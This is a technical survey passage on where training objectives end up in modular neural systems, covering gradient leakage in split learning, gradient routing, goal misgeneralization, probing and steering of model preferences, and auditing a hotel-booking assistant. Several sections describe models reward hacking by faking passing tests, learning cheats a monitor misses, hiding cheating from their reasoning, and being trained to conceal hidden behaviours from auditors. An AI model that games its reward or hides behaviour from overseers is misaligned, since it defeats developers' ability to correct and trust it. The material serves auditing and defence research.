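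Replacing some labels with wrong ones removes information. Zmushko and colleagues tested a version of this, based on randomised response, on DeBERTa and SST-2. At the strictest setting, leakage was only 55.3, but accuracy was 75.7%, lower than the 82.9% of a head trained without adapters. At a looser setting, the adapters learned the task well and accuracy rose to 92.3%, but leakage rose to 97.2. Zmushko and colleagues found no setting that trained stably.

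### Sending the gradient of a different loss

Miao and colleagues designed *Gradient Mirage* (August 2026) to protect a client's texts from gradient matching by the server in the U-shaped layout. The client sends gradients that no text would produce under the loss the attacker assumes:

1. The client computes the loss on every token and uses it to train the head. It discards the gradient that this loss would send to the server.
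2. It computes a second loss on about 60% of the tokens. The selection changes at every step and includes tokens that the model finds easy and tokens that it finds hard.
3. It multiplies each selected token's loss by a random number between 1,500 and 2,000.
4. It randomly changes the direction of the resulting gradient, keeps its length, and sends it to the server.
5. When the gradient has passed through the server's layers and reached the client's first layers, the client divides it by 1,750 to restore the normal scale.

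The table gives results for programming instructions at the stronger of two direction settings. Text recovery is the ROUGE-L score, which was 0.99 or 1.00 without protection. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, so lower is better.

| Model | Text recovery, protected | Perplexity, unprotected | Perplexity, protected | Perplexity, head trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
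| Llama 3 8B | 0.20 | 4.44 | 4.45 | 4.83 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.10 | 4.73 | 4.82 | 4.96 |
| DeepSeek-LLM 7B | 0.07 | 4.38 | 5.30 | 5.44 |

An attacker who also estimated the scale of the gradients did no better against Llama 3, scoring about 0.21. Llama 3 kept nearly all the benefit of training more of the model than just the head, while DeepSeek kept about an eighth of it.

Even for Llama 3, training the server's layers helped little. With the weaker direction setting, Miao and colleagues froze those layers and let gradients pass through them to the client's first layers. Perplexity rose from 4.42 to 4.48 on programming, from 7.19 to 7.23 on everyday physics and from 10.50 to 10.59 on mathematics. The client could therefore have kept the objective out of the server's weights completely, with an increase in perplexity of about 1%. It would still have needed to disguise the gradient messages,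 because the server would have kept receiving them.

### Blocking gradients and moving the cut

A stop-gradient can keep the reward's gradients out of a module, but the reward may still influence the module through its training data, as it did with Stooke and colleagues' encoders.

Moving the cut towards the input makes model completion less accurate, but the platform's remaining layers still learn from the seller's gradients. The seller also has to run the rest of the network itself.

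Stop-gradients and earlier cuts treat every example alike. They can't let a module learn one behaviour from the objective and keep another out.

### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a method that blocks gradients for some examples and not for others. Let *a* be the output of some part of the network, sg the stop-gradient function and *m* a mask chosen for each example. The network passes on

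*m* · *a* + (1 − *m*) · sg(*a*).

An engineer can control which gradients pass through an activation *a* by replacing it with *m* · *a* + (1 − *m*) · stopgrad(*a*), where *m* is a mask and stopgrad keeps the value of *a* but blocks its gradient. The expression always equals *a*, so predictions don't change. During the backward pass, gradients pass through where *m* = 1 and are blocked where *m* = 0. The engineer's choice of masks determines which parts of the network learn from which examples.

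In a simple test, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct them. They let the digits 0 to 4 train only the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 only the last 16, and added a penalty that favoured small values. They then trained a new decoder to reconstruct the images from the last 16 numbers alone. It could reconstruct 5 to 9, but it produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. A network trained on only one group of digits could reconstruct the other group well, so choosing the training data isn't enough to produce this separation.

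The method can also affect unmarked examples. Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million parameters and restricted what it learned from the word "California" to one number in its internal features. That number also became associated with "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento", although the masks covered only "California". They call this effect absorption. Marked examples create a useful feature in the chosen place, and the network also uses that feature for related examples, which reduces the pressure to learn the same thing elsewhere.

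Absorption matters when labels are incomplete. Cloud and colleagues tried to remove knowledge of forests from a small model trained on children's stories. They added extra neurons, directed learning from forest stories into them, and deleted them after training. When only some of the forest stories were labeled, this method removed more forest knowledge than leaving the labeled stories out of training did. It also made the model worse at other stories, especially when more text was directed to the extra neurons.

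Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related words to chosen neurons in a larger model, with 700 million parameters. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and 1.94 on ordinary web text. After brief retraining on web text and then on two virology texts, the remaining increases were 0.18 and 0.03, respectively. The virology knowledge was therefore harder to restore, but the deleted neurons had clearly also been important for processing ordinary text.

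### A separate module for each behaviour

Cloud and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment comes closest to controlling what a reward teaches a module. An agent moves around a 25-square grid that contains a diamond and a ghost. The designers want it to go to the diamond, but they can't always tell which one it has reached. They have oversight of each square with a fixed probability, and the agent can see which squares they oversee. The agent could therefore learn to behave well only where they have oversight.

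The agent's network has a diamond module, a ghost module and a gate that sets how much weight each gets. If an episode ends at a square with oversight, only the module for that square learns from it, and the gate learns to favour that module there. If it ends without oversight, the whole network learns in the usual way. After training, the designers use the diamond module to steer the agent.

Cloud and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods. One punished the agent for reaching the ghost under oversight and rewarded it for every other ending. The agent learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and seek nearby ghosts elsewhere. The other trained the agent only on episodes that ended under oversight, and the agent failed to learn the task at all. It probably failed because it had never trained on episodes that ended at squares without oversight, and it could see which squares those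 were. A lack of data doesn't explain the failure, since training on an equally small share of episodes did eventually work when the designers could tell how every episode had ended.

With routing, the diamond module did fairly well with oversight on only 1% of squares. At 5%, it matched what the other methods achieved with six times as much oversight. The module still learned from the reward, but it mostly learned how to reach diamonds. This set-up is very simple, and it requires the network to behave sensibly when one module is switched off. Cloud and colleagues point out that networks don't do this in general. They also found that results depended heavily on which data they routed, where they sent it and how strong the masks were.

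### Reward hacking in language models

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies gradient routing to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in ways its developers didn't intend. Developers often lower the reward when a monitor detects this, but the model may then learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

The GRAFT method adds two adapters to a frozen language model, one to keep and one to delete. When the monitor flags an attempt, only the disposable adapter learns from it, and its update is doubled. Both adapters learn from all other attempts. The monitor never changes the reward, so fooling it doesn't increase the reward. The kept adapter also trains alone on a separate task where cheating is impossible, to make sure it works without the other.

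The masks required a change to the optimiser. Adam divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients, which would partly undo any deliberate increase or decrease in those gradients. Ward and colleagues therefore calculate that size from the gradients each weight would have had without masks.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target value. It returned a solution and code to test it, and got the full reward if the solution passed that test. It could cheat by returning a test that always passes, by removing the rule that each number may be used only once, or by substituting an easier problem. The monitor could detect only tests that always pass.

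A reward penalty stopped the model from using such tests, but the model then removed the rule about the numbers in about 26% of its attempts. With GRAFT, the model cheated in up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were active, and almost never after Ward and colleagues deleted the disposable one. On a version where cheating was impossible, it also solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. When they trained two adapters without routing and deleted one, the model still cheated about 22% of the time, so deletion alone doesn't explain the result.

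This experiment is a weak test of absorption. With GRAFT, the model never started cheating in ways the monitor missed, probably because detectable cheating already earned the full reward. The disposable adapter therefore had little undetected cheating to absorb.

Ward and colleagues' experiments with a much smaller model, of 135 million parameters, are more informative on this point. In one, the model answered simple questions and could earn extra reward by adding words such as "actually" or "indeed", but the monitor didn't detect "indeed". Ordinary training taught the model to use both words often, and penalising detected cheating taught it to use "indeed" consistently. In this and five similar tasks, routing the detected cases was enough to suppress the undetected ones too. But to preserve performance on the intended task, they also had to penalise detected cheating when the adapter they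 meant to keep was working alone, so the monitor did affect the reward that adapter learned from.

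## Where a goal resides in a chain of modules

Ward and colleagues could remove cheating by deleting an adapter because they had routed the training so that cheating would collect there. Most systems have no module set aside like this, so anyone who wants to know where a goal resides has to look for it. "Finding" a goal in a module could mean any of the following:

1. The objective is decodable from the module. Someone with access to the module's messages, weights or outputs can recover information about the objective.
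2. The system uses that information. Changing it changes what the system does.
3. The goal is transferable. Another system that receives the module moves towards the same outcome.

Each claim is harder to establish than the one before, and label leakage is evidence only for decodability. An attacker who infers purchases from gradient messages learns nothing about what the encoder does. Model completion puts the encoder into a new system, but the attacker's labelled examples determine what the new head predicts. If the original head has no other input, it must use something in the features, but not necessarily what the attacker found.

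*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites experiments that removed the information a probe had detected and measured how behaviour changed. The probe's accuracy did not reliably indicate how much the task depended on that information. This supports Barez and colleagues' warning that decodable information may go unused.

### One encoder, two opposite goals

In the opening example, the encoder gave a user the features (0.5, 1.5), and the head computed twice the first feature minus the second, which gave a score of −0.5. Suppose a second user has the features (1.5, 0.5), which give a score of 2.5. A system that advertises to whoever scores highest picks the second user. If an engineer reverses the signs of the head's weights, the scores become 0.5 and −2.5, and the system picks the first user. It now avoids likely buyers, although the encoder hasn't changed. An encoder can therefore represent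 the difference between good and bad outcomes without determining which the system pursues.

Training for a goal and training for its opposite may produce the same encoder. The first user bought, and the gradient message was (−1.24, 0.62). If the seller had instead scored non-purchases as 1 and started with the reversed head, *y* for the same user would be 0 and *p* would be 0.62, so the message would be 0.62 × (−2, 1) = (−1.24, 0.62), as before. The two heads get opposite updates and remain opposites, so the platform receives the same messages throughout training and ends up with the same encoder.

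Engineers usually start a head from random weights, with any set of weights as likely as the same set with its signs flipped. The encoder then contains no information about which outcome the seller scored as 1. Zmushko and colleagues' attacker could use one labelled sentence to tell which cluster was which, but would not learn from any number of them which kind of sentence the client wanted more of.

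This symmetry holds only if the training data is the same for both goals. In reinforcement learning, an agent that seeks ghosts sees more of them than one that avoids them, so its encoder may show signs of which goal it was trained for.

### Moving the score across the cut

Engineers can also move part of the computation from one module to the other. They multiply the encoder's output by an invertible matrix *A* and have the head apply the inverse first. The two cancel, so every score stays the same. Take

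*A* = [[2, −1], [0, 1]], *A*⁻¹ = [[0.5, 0.5], [0, 1]].

The new first feature is twice the old first feature minus the old second, which is the score. The head's weights change from (2, −1) to (2, −1)*A*⁻¹ = (1, 0), so the head only outputs that feature. The table compares this with the other arrangements.

| Arrangement | First user's features | Second user's features | Head's weights | Scores | System picks |
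|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 0.5) | (2, −1) | −0.5, 2.5 | Second user |
| Head reversed | (0.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 0.5) | (−2, 1) | 0.5, −2.5 | First user |
| *A* after the encoder, *A*⁻¹ before the head | (−0.5, 1.5) | (2.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | −0.5, 2.5 | Second user |
| Features and head both reversed | (−0.5, −1.5) | (−1.5, −0.5) | (−2, 1) | −0.5, 2.5 | Second user |

The head weighs the features against each other in the original arrangement, but the encoder does this once *A* is in place. In the last row, the system seeks buyers even though it has the same head that made it avoid them in the second row. The original system and the last two systems behave identically for every possible user, so no behavioural test could show which module weighs the features or which one determines the sign.

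A linear probe would find the score equally well with or without the matrix *A*, because the probe can learn to undo it. But *A* changes the distances between users' features, so an attack that relies on clustering could become more or less accurate while the system's behaviour stayed the same.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every such arrangement for two-layer linear networks. To show how much freedom a nonlinear network has, they also trained one with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then adjusted its weights until its activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before.

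### Arrangements that training favours

Training may favour some of these arrangements over others. Braun and colleagues proved that when random noise disturbs the weights of a two-layer linear network, the expected loss is lowest for the arrangement that minimises

‖features‖² + ‖head weights‖²,

summed over the training examples, if the noise in each layer is scaled suitably. For the two users in the table, this sum is 10 both in the original arrangement and with *A*. With *A*, however, the head ignores the second feature. Dropping it reduces the sum to 7.5, and shrinking the remaining feature while enlarging the head's weight to match reduces it to 5.1. Resistance to this kind of noise thus favours an encoder that keeps only what the task needs.

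Noise in the inputs and accuracy on new data don't have this effect. Braun and colleagues suggest that methods that keep weights small may have it, and ordinary training often tends towards small weights even without them, so there is reason to expect some order in trained networks. But this doesn't determine where the preference is, because the best arrangements still include every rotation and reflection of the features, one of which reverses all the signs.

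To locate a goal, researchers have to examine a particular trained network and change its parts. They also need to know which goal to look for, and the training objective is not always a reliable guide.

### Goals that the reward leaves open

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game that gives a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but usually ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

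In the ordinary training levels, a probe that seems to detect "the agent is about to reach the coin" could just as well be detecting "the agent is about to reach the wall". *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that an agent with the wrong goal can still earn close to the maximum expected reward if situations that separate the two goals are rare enough in training. The paper proposes training the agent on the situations where it falls furthest short of the best possible reward, and proves that this prevents the problem.

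The actor and the critic in CoinRun also learned different goals. The critic predicted the highest value for positions beside the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the actor kept moving right in all 114 cases, though it would have stopped at the wall if it had shared the critic's goal. Both were heads on the same encoder, so training had produced one set of features that served two goals. A new agent trained with this critic would probably seek walls, although nobody rewarded the original agent for touching one.

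### A target inside a maze solver

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for a goal inside another of Langosco and colleagues' agents. This agent had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. Three distances, including the one between the cheese and the corner, predicted the choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

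About halfway through the network, there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected them and found 11 that were active where the cheese was. They tested these channels in two ways:

- They replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze. If the cheese was in another place there, the agent's most likely move at the point where it had to choose changed in 40% of 200 mazes. If the cheese was in the same place, it changed in 11%.
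- They set one activation, out of 32,768, to a high value. The agent then often went to the matching place in the maze and ignored the real cheese.

They measured how well they could redirect the agent by averaging the probability of each step on the way to a chosen square. The average was 0.647 when they changed one activation and 0.695 when they changed one in each of the 11 channels. Moving the cheese worked better than either, so other parts of the network must also have tracked the cheese.

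The location of the cheese, the objective's target, can therefore be decoded from these channels, and the agent uses it. But the later layers turn that location into movement towards the cheese, and reversing their response would presumably make the agent avoid the same square. The experiments don't show that the channels would make a different agent seek cheese.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar result for plans. Probes decoded an agent's planned moves from its activations. When the researchers wrote a worse plan into the same place, the agent carried it out, which shows that it used the plans encoded there.

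### Preferences in language models

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a 20-billion-parameter language model move through a grid towards a goal square. Nonlinear probes could recover the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, but this doesn't show that the model used them. In mazes with a key that opened nothing, the agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and we can't tell from its moves alone whether it wanted the key or made a mistake.

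The evidence about preferences is stronger. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, repeatedly asked Gemma-3-27B which of two tasks it would rather do, and calculated from its choices how much it favoured each task. A linear probe on the model's activations predicted these ratings for new tasks with a correlation of 0.87. They then added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. The model chose the first task about 1% or 99% of the time, depending on the sign. A random direction of the same size had no effect, so the model uses the information the probe detects when it chooses.

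Gilg and colleagues also told the model to play an evil character, whose preferences tended to conflict with the usual ones. The direction found with the ordinary assistant still predicted the evil character's choices, though less well (a correlation of 0.24), and still controlled them. Harmful tasks scored 4.52 lower than harmless ones along this direction for the ordinary assistant, but 1.15 higher for the evil character.

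This resembles the reversed head, but the reversal happens earlier. In both cases, the later layers promote whatever scores high, and the layers before them determine what scores high. An auditor who looked only at the later layers might not be able to tell the assistant from the evil character. The preference probe generalised best at layer 32, while steering changed preferences best at layer 23.

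In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied directions for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across 64 activities, from appealing to repugnant, these directions strongly predicted which activities the model preferred. Adding a direction while the model read an option changed its preference for that option, which is again evidence that the model uses these directions.

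### Value and confidence

Sometimes a model uses the information for something other than choosing. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a direction in Qwen3-8B that shows whether the model is on the right track. They wrote 300 conversations in which a model guessed a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and was told after each attempt whether it had succeeded. They compared the activations just before and after the text satisfied the rule.

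Increasing the activations along the resulting direction made the model more confident and less likely to change its approach to mathematics problems, and decreasing them had the opposite effect.

Jiang and colleagues then trained 50 copies of the model to prefer a particular word. The share of trials in which that word had the highest value among the options rose from 21% to 36.2%. When they trained models to avoid a word instead, the share in which it had the lowest value rose from 21.9% to 27.3%. So training weakly encoded the objective in this direction. But raising a word's value in the question didn't make the model choose it more often. The model uses the direction to set its confidence, and the preference for the word seems to be somewhere else.

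Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether the model would answer correctly. The probe worked with fewer than 1% of the neurons. In a model trained by reinforcement learning, setting the most important 1% of neurons in a single layer to zero reduced accuracy on mathematics problems from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Zeroing random neurons changed accuracy by less than two points. Zeroing the selected neurons in one of these layers hardly affected the recall of facts.

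The model evidently needs these neurons for mathematics, but not necessarily because they estimate success. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and note that the neurons may just be among those with unusually large activations. They also found such neurons in several models with different training, so the neurons' presence is weak evidence of what a model learned from a particular reward.

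A steering direction that changes a model's choice between two values may have little to do with those values in particular. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) describes directions in Qwen2.5-7B that shift the balance between pairs of values, such as honesty and wellbeing. Directions made for one pair moved the balance between other pairs by more than ten points in 86% of 90 comparisons, and some random directions also had large effects.

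### Small trained vectors

Researchers can train a small component and measure how much of the effect of reinforcement learning it reproduces, instead of searching for a goal in a finished model. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that adding one trained vector per layer to an otherwise frozen model matched full reinforcement learning on standard mathematics tests. Like Morris and colleagues, the researchers think training drew on skills the model already had.

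*Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (Cai, Cao et al., 2026) trained such vectors to imitate models already trained with reinforcement learning. On most tasks, the vectors recovered over 85% of the improvement from that training, so the model clearly used them.

But the vectors don't mark a unique location. Cai and colleagues trained further sets, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the first set reached 67.5% accuracy on a science test, and the eighth, used alone, still reached 62.0%. An auditor who found and removed one effective direction could leave many others that work nearly as well.

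Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, found that vectors trained by reinforcement learning also work in other models of the same family. This is evidence that a component trained in one model can move another towards the same outcome. But the vectors may transfer something more like a habit than a goal, because the vector in the last layer mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with words such as "To" or "Step".

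### Moving components between models

The closest test of whether a goal can transfer comes from models that give harmful advice. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter language model, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous advice about extreme sports. All three also began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

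For each copy, Haseeb and Tahir found the direction that separated harmful answers from harmless ones. They then ranked 368 attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, by how far each one moved the activations in that direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those from the original model, and separately did the same with random heads from the same layers. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after each replacement.

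| Fine-tuned on | No change | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports advice | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The models therefore use these heads to produce harmful answers, although the test had only nine questions, with 16 answers to each.

Haseeb and Tahir next copied the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model to another and measured how strongly the receiving model favoured a given harmful answer over a harmless one. On average, the copied outputs had between 59% and 119% of the effect of the receiving model's own heads. But the receiving model already tended to give harmful answers, and the rest of its network had adapted to heads like these.

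Putting the heads' outputs into the original, harmless model is a stricter test. The top five heads from the medical copy moved the original model's activations 22% of the way towards the copy's along the harmful direction. Heads from the finance copy moved them 48% of the way and heads from the sports copy 52%, while random heads moved them 3% to 5%. A shift in activations does not show that the model would give harmful answers, and all of these models came from the same original. The result is still the best evidence here that part of a learned tendency can move with a component.

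## Auditing a system made of several modules

Haseeb and Tahir knew which tendency they were looking for and had a copy of the model from before fine-tuning. An auditor may have only a complaint about a whole system and several modules that could be responsible.

Suppose a travel company runs an assistant that recommends and books hotels. Guests complain that it didn't mention problems, such as mould or building work, that earlier reviews had described. The company never asked for this, but it did want bookings, and an assistant that leaves out bad news may get more of them. The assistant has four modules:

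- The planner is a language model with an adapter. It decides what to search for, when to call tools and what to tell the writer. The company trained it by reinforcement learning over 20,000 sessions, with a reward of 1 if the user booked and 0 if not.
- The retriever finds reviews. It received no reward and no gradients from the other modules. The company fine-tuned it on the searches and chosen reviews from those sessions that ended in a booking.
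- The writer is a frozen language model that turns the reviews and the planner's instructions into an answer.
- The scoring tool condenses a hotel's reviews into a mark out of ten. The company tried 32 versions from outside suppliers and kept the one that led to the most bookings.

| Module | How bookings affected it | What it could have learned | Most useful test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | The reward scaled its updates | To skip searches for complaints, or to ask the writer for good points only | Pair it with the original retriever |
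| Retriever | They determined its training data | To rank complaints low | Compare it with a copy trained on randomly chosen sessions |
| Writer | Only through the planner's instructions | Nothing | Check its weights, then vary its instructions |
| Scoring tool | The company selected it by bookings | Nothing after the supplier delivered it, but the winning version may ignore complaints | Compare it with the 31 rejected versions |

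### The record of training

To fill in the second column, the auditor needs a record of every way the objective could have reached each module. For each module, the record should list the losses whose gradients reached it, any reward that scaled its updates, its training data, how the company chose that data, and any rejected alternatives. If another model wrote some of the data, the record should name that model and its starting weights, since traits pass more easily between models that started from the same weights.

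The retriever shows why an auditor can't rule out the reward's influence on a module just because the module never saw the reward. If 10% of sessions ended in a booking, the planner's 20,000 rewards contained at most about 9,400 bits. Anyone with the full log could work out all of those rewards from the list of sessions that the company kept for the retriever, so the selection contains as much information about bookings as the rewards did. The retriever may have absorbed very little of it, but we can't tell how much from the record. The limit is tighter for the scoring tool, because a choice among 32 versions passes on at most five bits.

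A developer's own account of these routes can be wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. This raised the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

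An accurate record can also mislead auditors if it tracks which outputs were penalised instead of which weights were trained. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes language models trained by reinforcement learning in simple environments. When the researchers penalised a model for mentioning in its final output that it had cheated, its reasoning stopped mentioning the cheating too. They hadn't penalised the reasoning, but the same weights produced both, so the penalty on the output could also change the reasoning. In the hotel assistant, a penalty on the planner's instructions could change the planner's private reasoning in the same way, but it couldn't change the writer's weights.

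### Before and after joint training

The auditor can check the writer by comparing its weights with the published original. If they are identical, the company's training stored nothing in them. The writer may still leave out problems because of the planner's instructions. To test this, the auditor can give the writer the same 500 sets of reviews twice, once with the original planner's instructions and once with the trained planner's. If the writer omits problems only with the trained planner's instructions, the cause is in the planner.

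The company never changed the scoring tool, so the auditor should compare it with the rejected versions. If the chosen version scores hotels with serious complaints much higher than most of the rejected ones do, selection probably favoured a tool that overlooks complaints. The supplier may also have trained the tool on its own booking data, but only the supplier's records would show that.

The retriever did change, so the auditor can run the same searches through the old and new versions. Suppose serious complaints made up 30% of the top ten results before fine-tuning and 12% afterwards. Fine-tuning on any hotel searches might have had some effect like this, so the auditor fine-tunes another copy of the original on the same number of randomly chosen sessions. If complaints make up 27% of that copy's top ten results, fine-tuning in general accounts for 3 of the 18 points, and choosing sessions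 by booking accounts for the other 15. The auditor should repeat this with several random samples, because two training runs on similar data can differ by a few points.

The size of the change in a module's weights is much less useful, as both the random-label experiments and Morris and colleagues' 13-parameter adapter showed.

Changes in activations can be more informative than prompting. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Minder and colleagues in which a language-model agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent inferred the subject of the fine-tuning data significantly more accurately than prompting-based methods did. But narrow fine-tuning changes a small and easily interpreted part of a model's features, so a tendency that developed gradually over broad training may be harder to find this way.

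### A probe for complaints

A probe on the retriever's features could almost certainly identify reviews with serious complaints. It would probably predict bookings too, because people avoid hotels with mould. Neither result would be evidence against the retriever, because the original version also had to recognise complaints to answer a search for "mould".

The auditor should therefore run the same probe on the original retriever, along with a control task. Even if the probe works better on the fine-tuned version, the result is ambiguous, because a retriever needs the same information to rank complaints first as to rank them last. A better test is to remove the information the probe detects from the retriever's features and run the searches again. If complaints move up the ranking, the retriever was using that information to push them down. If nothing changes, the retriever may not use that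 information, or its features may still contain it elsewhere.

### Recombination

In a recombination test, the auditor pairs a module with a partner it didn't train with, such as an earlier version of another module. Here the auditor combines the original and trained planners with the original and fine-tuned retrievers, and keeps the writer and scoring tool unchanged. Every test concerns a hotel with a serious problem that its reviews mention. The table shows the percentage of answers that mention the problem, using invented numbers.

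| | Original retriever | Fine-tuned retriever |
|---|---|---|
| Original planner | 80 | 60 |
| Trained planner | 70 | 20 |

The original planner always runs a separate search for complaints, so the system finds many problems even with the fine-tuned retriever. The trained planner skips that search, but the original retriever still returns some complaints among its ordinary results. When the trained planner is combined with the fine-tuned retriever, the system misses most complaints.

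Testing each new module separately in the original system would show a loss of 20 points for the retriever and 10 for the planner, which together explain only half of the 60-point fall. Starting from the final system instead, restoring the original retriever recovers 50 points and restoring the original planner recovers 40, which adds up to more than the whole fall. The auditor could average the two figures for each module to get its Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint effect. This gives 35 points for the retriever and 25 for the planner, which add up to 60. But these averages don't show the most useful finding, that half of the damage occurs only when the two modules work together.

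Each module with two versions doubles the number of possible systems, so ten such modules give 1,024. Replacing only one or two modules at a time takes 55 tests, plus one of the original system, but would miss an effect that requires replacing three together.

A swap can also change behaviour because the modules no longer fit together. The frozen scorer in *Re³Rank*, for example, had become dependent on the original generator's style. The auditor should therefore measure something unrelated to the complaint in every pairing, such as how often the assistant gets the price right. If a swap also lowers that accuracy, a drop in reported problems is weak evidence about concealment.

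Swaps are easier to interpret when modules exchange text than when they exchange features. In the advertising example, the original system targets buyers, and so does the version with both features and head reversed. But if an auditor combined the original encoder with the reversed head, the resulting system would avoid buyers. Training a new head avoids this mismatch but has the same drawback as model completion, because the new training examples determine what the head targets.

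Pairing the fine-tuned retriever with a planner trained for a different objective is a stricter test. The company could train another planner with the original retriever and reward it according to guests' ratings after their stay, which would encourage it to look for problems. If the auditor then swapped in the fine-tuned retriever and the assistant still missed problems, the retriever's bias would be strong enough to persist even when the planner works against it. The company must not train the new planner with the fine-tuned retriever, because the planner could learn to compensate for the bias and hide it from the auditor.

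All of these tests work only if the company kept the earlier versions. Without the original planner and retriever, the auditor would have only the 20% in the bottom right of the table.

### Testing the whole system

The auditor can still test the assistant as a whole by planting serious complaints in the reviews and counting how often the answers mention them. This test requires no access to the modules. It can establish that the assistant conceals problems, but not which module is responsible.

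If the assistant mentions the problem in all 300 tests, the auditor can be 95% confident that it omits fewer than 1% of such problems, because an assistant that omitted 1% would pass all 300 tests only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). This bound applies only to cases like the ones tested. If no test included a user who seemed about to leave, the assistant might still conceal problems from such users.

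Sheshadri and colleagues summarise two tests of how well auditors find a hidden behaviour when they don't know what to look for. In one, by Marks and colleagues (2025), three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting its reward. In the other, by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only send prompts and read the replies failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

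Human teams can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI auditor. They built 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They trained some versions on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and others on documents that described it, then trained all of them further to stop them from confessing.

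The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target, and in most tests it also had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on every version with each set of tools.

| What the auditor had | Behaviour found (%) |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5 |
| Raw text for the target to continue, many prompts | 58.0 |
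| The target writes the user's next message, many prompts | 53.2 |
| The auditor fixes the start of the target's reply, many prompts | 51.6 |
| Any of these three methods, auditor writes its own prompts | 34.5–35.0 |
| Conversations from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9 |
| Activations steered towards honesty | 22.3 |

In the three most successful set-ups, a second model wrote a varied set of prompts and the auditor read all the results. Having the methods available wasn't enough, because when the auditor had to write the prompts itself, it never tried raw text continuation in two thirds of the runs where it could have. Steering the models towards honesty made the audits less successful because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditor followed these false leads.

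These figures rest on a lenient scoring rule that counted a run as a success if any of the auditor's ten guesses was right, so a successful auditor could still have made nine wrong guesses. A company deciding which module to replace would need to know which guess to believe.

How the models were trained affected the auditor's success as much as its tools did. Averaged across tools, the auditor found 51.3% of behaviours in the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and then from examples of replies that didn't confess. It found only 22.2% in the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and whose later training also penalised confessions. In that group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. The planner in the hotel assistant never trained on descriptions of its own behaviour, so it is probably more like the harder models, although none of the 56 models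 learned its behaviour by reinforcement learning.

Access to activations helped the auditor on some models and was a distraction on others. Five tools that use activations raised the average success rate in the easiest group from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models whose training had penalised confessions. In one case, the behaviour to be found was writing code that passes specific tests without solving the problem. A tool that breaks activations into interpretable features pointed to competitive programming formats, a good clue, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. An auditor of the hotel assistant could likewise notice that the retriever has a feature for complaints but never test whether complaints rank low.

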